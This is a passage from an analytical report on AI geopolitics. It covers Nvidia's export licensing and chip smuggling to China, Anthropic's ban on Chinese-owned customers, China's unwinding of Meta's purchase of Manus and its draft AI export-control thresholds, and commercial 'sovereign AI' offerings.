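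Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time, and it also announced a new board committee for national security and export controls (Now財經, *【對華策略有變？】英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因*, 2026). The committee's chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The halt may have been a response to that pressure, but it could also reflect poor margins or a shortage of chips for better-paying customers.

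### When one permission costs the other

Steps Nvidia takes to satisfy one government can antagonise the other. It sold weaker chips in China to comply with US controls. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that this discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers and broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Tracking features in its chips would reassure the US government about smuggling but confirm the Chinese government's suspicions about backdoors. Nvidia told investors that under current conditions it cannot create a competitive data-centre product for wide sale in China that both governments would approve.

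The delays are expensive too, because Nvidia has to order chips long before it knows whether it can deliver them. It took $4.9 billion in charges for H20s and H200s it did not expect to sell, while its licensed sales of those chips from August 2025 to October 2026 came to at most about $3.4 billion.

Each government can also demand something in exchange for its permission. The US government charged money, while the Chinese government could ask for something less visible, such as a promise that a company buying H200s will also buy Chinese chips. Nvidia has little leverage over either government, because it cannot lawfully ship without a licence and cannot make a Chinese company place an order.

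### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country. A data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example, could buy 20,000 chips without a US licence and rent 12,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The developer would send its training code over the internet and get back the finished weights. Chinese customs could not block the chips because they never entered China, and US rules generally did not treat the rental as an export.

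Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's licensing rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies has closed much of this route. The Malaysian owner in the example would presumably need a licence, because a Chinese company uses more than half of its chips. A sale by Nvidia to a Malaysian company can now depend on who uses that company's data centres.

This will be hard to police because a tenant can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, Nvidia does not operate the data centre, and checks on customers inside China carry risks under Decree 834.

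Congress has considered going further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. In August, while the bill was still before Congress, Nvidia warned that it could prohibit cloud services for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The bill would also last longer than the November rule, which a later administration could withdraw without congressional approval.

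### Smuggling and the Senate

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He had resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct and returned as chief executive less than two weeks later. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he told the committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, the first time he had publicly acknowledged this. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

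Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang testified that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips but that it had found no proof, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, and the Justice Department was also investigating. Senators also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He denied giving her sensitive company information and said he did not believe she was a spy.

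Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His explanation has some merit. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to customers in Singapore but almost always shipped the products elsewhere. It told investors that US-based customers accounted for 99 percent of the controlled data-centre chips it billed there. The billing location is therefore a poor guide to where a chip will end up. But Nvidia earns the same money on a chip whether or not the buyer later smuggles it, so it has less reason than the government to look closely.

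The senators showed little interest in the distinction between licensed sales and smuggling. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with such technology without perpetual oversight (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

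Trump had called Huang twice during his absence from the company, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Their support did not protect Huang from the committee. A company may have a Commerce Department licence and still face legislators who think the department should never have granted it.

Several bills would give those legislators more control. The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales to China much as it can with arms sales. The Washington Sun reported that, as of 3 December, Congress was weighing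 stricter chip controls in this year's defence bill and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval to move ahead.

### Giving up the Chinese side

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies while it sought American chips. US officials feared that American technology would reach China through G42. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

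That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Brad Smith, who had proposed a digital Switzerland seven years earlier, joined the board of G42, which had to cut its ties with China to get American technology.

Giving up its Chinese suppliers eventually brought G42 the chips it wanted. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are far more powerful than anything Nvidia may sell to China. But G42 had given up the suppliers without knowing what it would get in return, and then waited almost two years. It still depends on the US government, which can refuse the next licence.

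Anthropic went further than US law required. It had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in China and other countries it does not serve, wherever the companies operate. The ban covers any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by such owners. A design firm in Dublin with a 60 percent shareholder in Shenzhen would lose access, but would normally keep it if that shareholder held 40 percent.

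Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to help China's armed forces or to build competing models. The last reason is commercial as well as strategic, since a company that sells access to a model has an interest in stopping rivals from learning from its output. The ownership test also excludes harmless businesses and can miss a Chinese user who rents access through someone else's account.

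Amodei later put the cost at several hundred million dollars in revenue, a large sum for a company whose revenue was running at about $5 billion a year when it made the decision. Anthropic had little in China to lose and could carry out the decision by closing accounts, whereas Nvidia cannot switch off chips it has already sold.

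## Moving a company out of its country of origin

Anthropic's ban on companies with Chinese majority owners gives Chinese founders a reason to change who owns their company. Relocation means moving some combination of headquarters, staff, shareholders and technology to another country, so that the original home government has less control over the company and other governments stop treating it as foreign.

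Manus is the best-known AI company to have tried to leave its country of origin. Its product is an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, such as market research or coding, with little supervision. The company moved from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale.

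### What founders and investors gain by leaving

Much of the attraction of moving is financial. Since January 2025 US rules have restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop some kinds of advanced AI, and a fund's lawyers may advise against a deal even where the rules allow it. In April 2025 the Californian firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at about $500 million, and the US Treasury reportedly asked whether the new rules covered it. An investment is easier to defend in such an inquiry if the company has its headquarters and most of its staff in Singapore. Such a company is also easier to sell to an American buyer, and many start-up investors get their money back through a sale. Anyone who invested in Manus at April's valuation would have roughly quadrupled their money at the price Meta paid in December.

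US controls on advanced chips apply to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Chinese developer has to move its parent company to escape them, not just open a branch in Singapore. Manus needed chips less than a model developer does because it built its agent on other companies' models. At launch, these included Claude, which Anthropic did not offer in China, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Losing its account with a model provider could harm such a company as much as a chip ban harms DeepSeek.

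A company may also move to reassure foreign customers. An agent that books travel or writes market reports may need a user's passwords and files, and a bank in Frankfurt may not want to give these to a company that Chinese intelligence services can order to cooperate. A Singaporean parent company helps with this concern only if the engineers who can read the data have also left China.

### The Chinese government's claim

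The Chinese government holds that technology developed in China stays subject to Chinese law when its owners move. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said that any enterprise engaged in outward investment, technology exports, data transfers or cross-border acquisitions must comply with Chinese law (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, Associated Press). In October the ministry's spokesperson gave a more precise test for exports of AI models, which is whether restricted technology leaves China. Under that test, it doesn't matter where the company has its headquarters. Suppose an engineer in Wuhan writes an agent's planning software and the company then moves her to Singapore with the code. If the software is on the restricted list, the company has exported it, whoever its shareholders are.

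The security argument is that China loses core technology when a company moves abroad. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) argue that China used to rely on imported technology but now also exports its own, so it has to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

This argument is fairly weak for Manus alone, because its agent depended partly on an American model, OpenAI already sold something similar, and nothing public suggests that Manus held state secrets. The argument is stronger as a policy for many companies. If every successful Chinese start-up moved to Singapore and sold itself to an American firm, the United States would get the results of work by engineers educated in China. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, Rong Zhihui (2026) writes that Manus developed its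 technology in China, set up a shell company in Singapore and sold the package to an American giant. The term "shell company" is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that most of Manus's employees were in Singapore. The Fudan Development Institute, a think tank in Shanghai, calls this kind of move going abroad "by taking a bath", meaning that the company washes off its Chinese identity.

The United States makes similar claims. Its export controls apply to foreign factories, and they also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California as an export. The US has also reversed completed purchases. In 2019, US officials made Kunlun, a Chinese company, agree to sell the American dating app Grindr because they feared what the Chinese government might do with the users' data.

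### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025 and became famous almost immediately. That summer it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Chinese press reports at the time said about 40 of 120 employees moved.

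Meta completed its purchase of Manus on 29 December. Rong puts the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services and operations in China. Those promises suited the US government, which might otherwise have worried about Chinese influence inside an American company. The Chinese government gained nothing from them, and they probably made the sale look worse in Beijing because Manus would lose its last Chinese shareholders and offices.

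Several Chinese agencies began an investigation within two weeks. In March the *Financial Times* reported that officials had called two of the founders to a meeting in Beijing and then told them not to leave the country during the review. The company had moved, but its founders were still Chinese citizens, and once they were in Beijing the authorities could stop them from leaving. An exit ban is powerful in a case like this because it takes effect before anyone has ruled on whether the sale was legal, and it puts pressure on the people whose cooperation the government needs to reverse the sale.

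On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required all the parties to withdraw. The commission did not name Meta or give reasons in its short statement. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry."

If Meta had ignored China's order about Manus, a Singaporean company, it could have lost advertising revenue, even though its apps are blocked in China. Chinese companies that advertise to foreign customers brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, several times what it had paid for Manus, and the Chinese government could have told them to advertise elsewhere. There is no public evidence that officials threatened to do this, but Meta may have recognized the risk without a threat.

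Meta and Manus took months to separate. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June. Meta also told its employees to stop using Manus, and Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete the data that some of them had generated since the day of the sale. They had until 23 August to make copies. Manus explained that it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). By early September it was operating independently under its founding team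 (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

An order like this can restore ownership but not secrecy. Meta had five months to learn how Manus built its agent before it separated the two companies' systems, and its engineers will remember what they saw. The order also seems to have left the move to Singapore in place, but the founders and investors lost the sale, and with it much of the financial reason for moving.

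### The law behind the order

The commission's order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for threats to national security. It works under the Foreign Investment Law of 2020 and review measures that took effect in January 2021. The measures cover foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, including the purchase of a Chinese company's shares or assets. If a banned deal has already closed, the buyer must dispose of what it bought and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The law makes the office's decisions final.

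All of this concerns investment in China, but Meta had bought a company based in Singapore. The commission must therefore have thought that enough of the business was still Chinese, but it has never explained which part. The simplest connection would be any Chinese subsidiaries, since a buyer of the parent company indirectly buys whatever it owns in China. Or the technology may have counted as a Chinese asset because engineers in Beijing and Wuhan had developed it. The commerce ministry's mention of data transfers in January suggests that the connection was information about Chinese users. The founders' citizenship made the exit bans possible, but it would be an odd reason to call the purchase of a foreign company an investment in China.

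Other founders would like to know which of these factors decided the case. If it was the subsidiaries, a company could avoid the problem by closing them well before a sale. Corporate reorganisation would not help if the deciding factor was where the engineers worked.

### The rules that followed

The commission had used a law on investment coming into China to stop a technology from leaving. China has since adopted or proposed rules about leaving. These rules restrict what Chinese companies themselves may do, unlike Decrees 834 and 835, which mainly counter foreign pressure on those companies.

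The regulations on outbound investment from China's State Council took effect on 1 July 2026. They cover transfers of staff and technical guidance as well as money. A founder who sends forty engineers to Singapore, or has a team in Wuhan train a new team in Singapore, may therefore need to satisfy Chinese officials even if the company spends very little abroad. Rong describes the regulations as a way to control a company's people and shares, while a separate catalogue lists the technologies the state wants to keep.

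That catalogue has existed since 2001. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may not export technologies it lists as prohibited, need a licence to export those it lists as restricted, and may freely export any others after registering the contract. The government has used the catalogue in a dispute over a company before. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added to it the technology for personalised recommendations, which is the most valuable part of TikTok.

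On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026), a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The ministries took comments until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list since.

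From the day the announcement was published until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. They must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the price. Registration covers sales of technology to foreigners and licences for its use abroad. It also covers any change that puts technology in China under a foreign owner or controller, which comes close to describing the Manus sale. Companies must register exports already under way, and must work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

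The ministry's spokesperson spoke at length about what the controls would not affect. The table shows how the draft would treat a model in the restricted category.

| What the company does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an API, app or website | Not an export of technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's device | Not an export of technology |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
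| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the full model on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology, or control of it, to a foreign buyer | Registration now; presumably an ordinary licence once the list is final |

A Chinese developer can therefore earn money from foreign users while keeping its weights in China, and it can publish the weights for everyone, but it has more difficulty giving them to one foreign company. This arrangement makes more sense as a way to keep companies and their engineers under Chinese authority while their products spread than as a way to keep secrets, since Meta can download published weights as easily as anyone else. Even an automatic licence requires the developer to tell the government what it is about to release.

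玉渊谭天, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week of the announcement and went ahead with open releases and foreign licences. It also says the ministries consulted leading companies on earlier drafts and adjusted some of the technical limits in response. This is an official view of the system's first few days, and both companies asked for things the government wants to encourage, so it gives little idea of how officials would treat a start-up that wanted to sell itself to Meta.

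### Which models would cross the thresholds

The announcement puts its technical limits in an annex. As Rong reports them, the core technology of a large model falls into the restricted category if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights);
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

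*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) also gives the 2 trillion figure and mentions "certain world-leading capabilities" as an alternative. The draft would also cover smaller models based on their training data. It would restrict models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data," the most sensitive class.

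A developer can estimate its training compute from two numbers. Models train on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The formula counts only active parameters because many large models are divided into sections and use only a few of them for any one token. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold. With 50 billion active parameters and the same data, the total is 6 × 10^24, or 6 percent of the threshold. The smaller model would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach it.

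The parameter threshold, by contrast, appears to count all parameters, active or not. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion at a time could therefore exceed the parameter threshold while staying far below the compute threshold. Developers in China who are short of chips have a strong reason to build such models, and the compute threshold alone might miss most of them.

Several Chinese models already exceed 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing developer Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion, according to 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceed 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the world's top ten, which would be enough by itself.

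Most of these models would escape the controls in practice because their developers have published the weights. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that models already open are exempt. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 is closed and therefore not exempt. Baidu would need a licence to install it in a Saudi data centre owned by someone else, but not to serve Saudi customers over the internet.

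The ranking condition is hard to plan for. A developer knows its model's parameter count, but a competitor's release can push the model from tenth place to eleventh overnight, and different tests give different rankings. The compute threshold is at least familiar, because a US rule of January 2025 used the same figure of 10^26 to control exports of closed weights. That rule also exempted published weights, though the Trump administration dropped it that May.

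It is not clear that any of these conditions would have covered Manus, which built on other developers' models, but the draft's limits on agents might have. According to Rong, the draft would restrict an agent's planning technology if the agent can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, divides the task correctly at least 80 percent of the time and completes at least 90 percent of the steps. It would also restrict technology that lets an agent choose among 200 or more outside tools with at least 90 percent accuracy. These thresholds are demanding for 2025 but much less so for late 2026, and founders would have to test their product to know whether it needs a licence.

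### Whether an earlier move would have worked

HeyGen, which makes software that generates videos of people talking, left China earlier in its life than Manus did. It began in Shenzhen in 2020, moved its headquarters to Los Angeles, closed its Shenzhen company and asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to American investors. In June 2024 Benchmark, which later backed Manus, led a $60 million investment in the company. The Chinese government did not publicly object.

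Timing is one explanation. HeyGen left when few people had heard of it and before Chinese officials saw such departures as a problem, while Manus moved months after a launch that had made it a source of national pride. The sale to Meta is another explanation. HeyGen never sold itself to a large American company, and the Chinese government acted against Manus only after the sale, about six months after the move. If Manus had stayed independent in Singapore, officials might have left it alone too.

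A late move can succeed if the old home government agrees to it. The founders of Yandex, a search and technology company, had spent more than two decades building it in Russia when its Dutch parent sought to leave the country after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the parent sold all its Russian businesses to Russian buyers for about $5.4 billion. Russia required sellers from countries it considered unfriendly to accept a discount of at least half. The move worked because Russia kept the search engine. The parent kept a few smaller businesses and a data centre in Finland, renamed itself Nebius and now rents out AI computing power from its headquarters in Amsterdam. In September 2025 Microsoft signed a contract with it worth $17.4 billion.

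Basing a company's headquarters abroad can achieve little if its ownership doesn't change. TikTok had headquarters in Los Angeles and Singapore, but the United States still passed a law in 2024 targeting its Chinese ownership.

These few cases suggest that a relocation's success depends more on what the company takes with it than on when it leaves. HeyGen moved before it had much that the Chinese government wanted, and Nebius left behind nearly everything the Russian government wanted. Manus took its engineers, technology and fame, then tried to transfer them to an American company. The sample may be misleading, because quiet, successful moves attract less attention than blocked ones.

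The Chinese rules of 2026 would make it harder to repeat what HeyGen did. A small company's technology might still fall below the catalogue's thresholds, but moving its engineers could now come under the outbound investment regulations. For some founders, the safest response will be to register and hire in Singapore before anyone writes any code. China would then lose the company from the start rather than after a few years. The founders would have no Chinese technology to export, though officials could still stop them from leaving China if they visited.

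## Offering foreign customers more control over the AI they use

A company can ease foreign customers' fears of its home government without relocating by letting them run more of the service themselves, so that an order from that government does less damage. Some companies keep ownership of their cloud but hire local staff to run it. Others install a model on the customer's machines or publish its weights, after which they cannot easily cut the customer off.

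There is a lot of money in offering foreign customers more control over the AI they use. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), cites reports that "sovereign AI" accounts for about $30 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 14 percent. But a company that gives customers more control over its model loses much of its say over how they use it, and often the income from hosting it.

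### What dependent states want

India wants AI that works in its own languages and under its own law. Froman found that the main worry at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 was losing access. At the summit, the Indian company Sarvam presented two language models it had trained in India. The country's IT ministry had chosen Sarvam to develop the first home-grown foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the appeal is that an Indian caller can speak to a model that understands her dialect, while Indian servers process the recording under Indian law.

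*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to the South Korean government's position. The answer helped prompt South Korean efforts to build national models. The government selected five teams and provided money, computing power and help with data centres.

European governments talk more about jurisdiction and continuity. In January 2026 France said it would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom in its administration with a French platform, and the European Central Bank chose the French cloud company OVHcloud for its digital euro project. In November Microsoft's email and meeting services failed while EU leaders were discussing AI in Dublin. *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron, the French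 developer Mistral and several lawmakers renewed their calls to rely less on American technology. Nobody had ordered the outage, but it gave officials a fair idea of how an order to cut off service would affect them.

The Gulf states have money and energy, and they want frontier systems in their own countries. Core42, a subsidiary of G42 in Abu Dhabi, promises to keep government and business data under national jurisdiction. The Emirates seem to care less about whose technology they use, given how much G42 gave up to get American chips.

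### Build a national model or keep several suppliers

Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia, has been telling governments since 2023 that every country needs to build its own sovereign AI. He argues that a country's data is a natural resource, and that the country should not export it and then buy it back in the form of a foreign model. Nvidia would benefit if countries followed this advice, because it sells the chips used to build AI.

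Ren Ito, co-founder and chairman of Sakana AI, gives nearly the opposite advice. His Tokyo company has worked on ways to combine several models, so he has an interest too. In *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, Ito (2026) argues that a leading model loses its advantage within months, and that a country spending tens of billions of dollars would still struggle to keep up with the largest technology firms. He thinks countries should secure access to the best models wherever they appear and learn to switch among them. If a ministry can move its work to another supplier in a day, a foreign government has less reason to cut off the first supplier. Ito adds that governments need experts who can test models for themselves, or foreign companies will end up shaping their choices.

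Whether the ability to switch AI providers deters anyone depends on who controls the alternatives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all subject to the US government, which restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. Ito proposes that Japan and other close allies persuade the United States that their technological strength serves American interests. It may well do so, but this approach leaves them relying on American goodwill.

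Open-weight models give foreign customers much more control, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis produced with Austria's defence ministry, argues that most states are wrong to compete for the most advanced AI. Open models have regularly caught up with the best closed ones within months, so a state can get AI that is good enough without building its own. Späth calls the realistic aim "managed dependency." He warns that open models may stop catching up if the leading companies get better at preventing others from copying their models.

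The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Few countries train a large model from scratch. Meinhardt and colleagues found that developers who adapt AI to a local language still mostly start from American open-weight models. A country that does this gets a model in its own language for a small part of the cost of training one from scratch. It also keeps people who know how to run the model, which Ito's plan requires too.

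Testing AI systems may even give a country some influence abroad. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studied South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states" that delay commitments and cooperate selectively with both the United States and China. Neither great power can verify the other's AI systems, so Tran thinks a capable country in between can win influence by testing and certifying them. This is still mostly theory, and it would work only if both powers accepted the certificates.

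A fallback is only useful if it works when it is needed. A health ministry might send nine-tenths of its work to the best American model and the rest to an open model running on its own machines. The second system would cost money and sometimes give worse answers, but the staff would already know how to use it and how much worse its answers were.

### Clouds with local staff and local boards

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell versions of their clouds that keep data inside a country or region. In the simplest versions, the company still owns and runs everything but adds technical controls. For example, a Microsoft customer can keep its encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud so that Microsoft cannot read the customer's stored data.

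Amazon has gone further in Europe with its European Sovereign Cloud, which is physically separate from the rest of its network and operated only by staff who live in the EU. Amazon has said that authorised European employees will have their own copy of the source code in case they are cut off from the parent company. But Amazon still owns the whole business through German subsidiaries.

Microsoft has put its European activities under a board made up only of European nationals. It also promises that staff living in Europe will approve and monitor every remote connection its engineers make to systems holding European customers' data. These staff will record each connection in a log that nobody can secretly change. In October 2026 Microsoft began to let European partner companies oversee these connections instead (Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline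 AI to its sovereign cloud*). This is an improvement because Microsoft can fire its own employee in Munich for refusing an instruction from headquarters, but it cannot fire a partner's employee.

In France, local companies run some cloud services that use American technology. The defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. A US order to Google does not bind Thales, though it could stop Google from sending S3NS new software.

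### National data centres

Nvidia sells complete data centres, which it calls AI factories, with chips, networking and software designed to work together. It can deliver some of them in as little as 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported such projects by June 2026. The owner is often the national telephone company, such as Ooredoo in Qatar. In many places, these projects gave local developers their first real access to advanced chips. The owner can run any model it likes but cannot be sure of getting more chips. US export controls, for example, delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

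OpenAI sells access to its models rather than ownership of them. Through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, it works with governments and local companies to finance data centres that run its models, adapts ChatGPT to local languages and brings it into schools. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 of these partnerships, about half of them connected with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Some countries pay partly in kind, as Iceland did by supplying language data.

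The partner country cannot inspect or retrain the model. It also depends on OpenAI's business plans, which can change without a government order. For example, OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in the United Kingdom in April 2026, less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI," but its first major foreign partner was the United Arab Emirates.

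### Models that customers run themselves

Some customers want a system that works with no connection to the seller. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each sell one, mostly to armies, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Stanciuc reports that since October, Microsoft has made more of its AI tools available on customers' own hardware. The seller of a disconnected system is in much the same position as Anthropic was with the Pentagon, where it could not see or stop what Claude was doing.

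Publishing a model's weights gives customers the most independence, and a company can afford it most easily if it earns its money from something else. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models because they run on Nvidia's chips. Mistral, which published the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web, also sells services to governments and companies that want a European supplier. Chinese developers have another reason to publish weights: a foreign bank that would never send its files to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. China's draft export controls would favour this approach by granting automatic licences for open releases.

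On 1 December Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Amazon can make money from customers who don't download Ergo by renting them the computers that run it. Open models have lagged closed ones by five to twelve months on standard tests, according to research that Tran cites. A customer who chooses an open model to avoid the risk of being cut off will therefore probably give up some quality.

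### The day after an order

The table shows what a European ministry would probably still have the day after the US government ordered American companies to stop serving it. This is inferred from how the companies build and sell each product, because no government has yet tested most of the products this way.

| Product | Who holds the weights | Who supplies updates and chips | Whose courts have authority | What still works |
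|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned cloud with local staff | The US cloud company | US companies | US and European | Nothing if the company obeys; if European staff refuse, the service without new updates |
| Cloud run by a local partner | The partner, for models it hosts | US companies | European over the partner, US over its supplier | The existing service, while the partner can maintain it |
| National data centre with OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and its chip suppliers | US and European | The building and chips, but not OpenAI's models |
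| National data centre with Nvidia | The owner, if it uses open weights | Nvidia | European over the owner, US over Nvidia | Installed chips and downloaded models |
| Licensed model on disconnected machines | The customer, under licence | The US seller | European over the customer, US over the seller | The model, until the licence or the software expires |
| Open weights on the ministry's machines | Anyone who downloads them | The developer, if it publishes again; mostly Nvidia for chips | European | Everything already installed |

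In every case the US government could also stop new chips from reaching the ministry, which would feel the loss only over years.

### The Stanford brief

Meinhardt and colleagues examined the main sovereignty products of five American companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. They relied on public material, chiefly the companies' own announcements, and counted a project only if the seller or its partner described it using particular terms. For example, an Nvidia project had to be called an "AI factory," and they left Amazon's ordinary regional data centres out of one category because Amazon did not market them as a sovereignty product. This method gives a good picture of what the companies promise, but checking whether the controls would hold would require tests, contracts or an actual shutdown.

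They concluded that the products often change how foreign customers depend on American companies without ending that dependence. A country that builds on Nvidia's software has the same trouble switching chipmakers as Chinese developers do. One that adopts OpenAI's models gets them in its own language but cannot inspect them. A customer who leaves one of these companies will probably go to another American one.

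The smaller companies the brief reviewed, such as Nscale in the United Kingdom, STACKIT in Germany and Sovereign Australia AI, all rely on foreign chips, clouds or models. They usually use "sovereign" to mean that the machines are in the country and subject to its law. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay, who co-wrote the brief, compared changing cloud providers to changing cable companies, except that the provider runs a whole country's AI. He added that governments can become more independent by investing in local start-ups.

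Stanford HAI, which published the brief, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Landay consults for Google. The institute says no outside body decides its findings. The brief is fairly critical of the funders' products, so the money does not seem to have softened the main conclusion. Readers might be a little more careful with its advice that governments accept some dependence on US providers, although Ito and Späth say much the same.

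A customer can benefit from rearranging its dependence without ending it. A ministry that moves from a hosted model to a downloaded one running on American chips still depends on the United States, but it now has several years to respond to a cut-off.

### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues compare the sale of sovereign AI with how American and British companies ran the oil industry in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Under concession agreements, governments gave these companies exclusive rights over land in return for a share of the proceeds. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as helping to build a modern nation. Nvidia uses similar language about its national projects.

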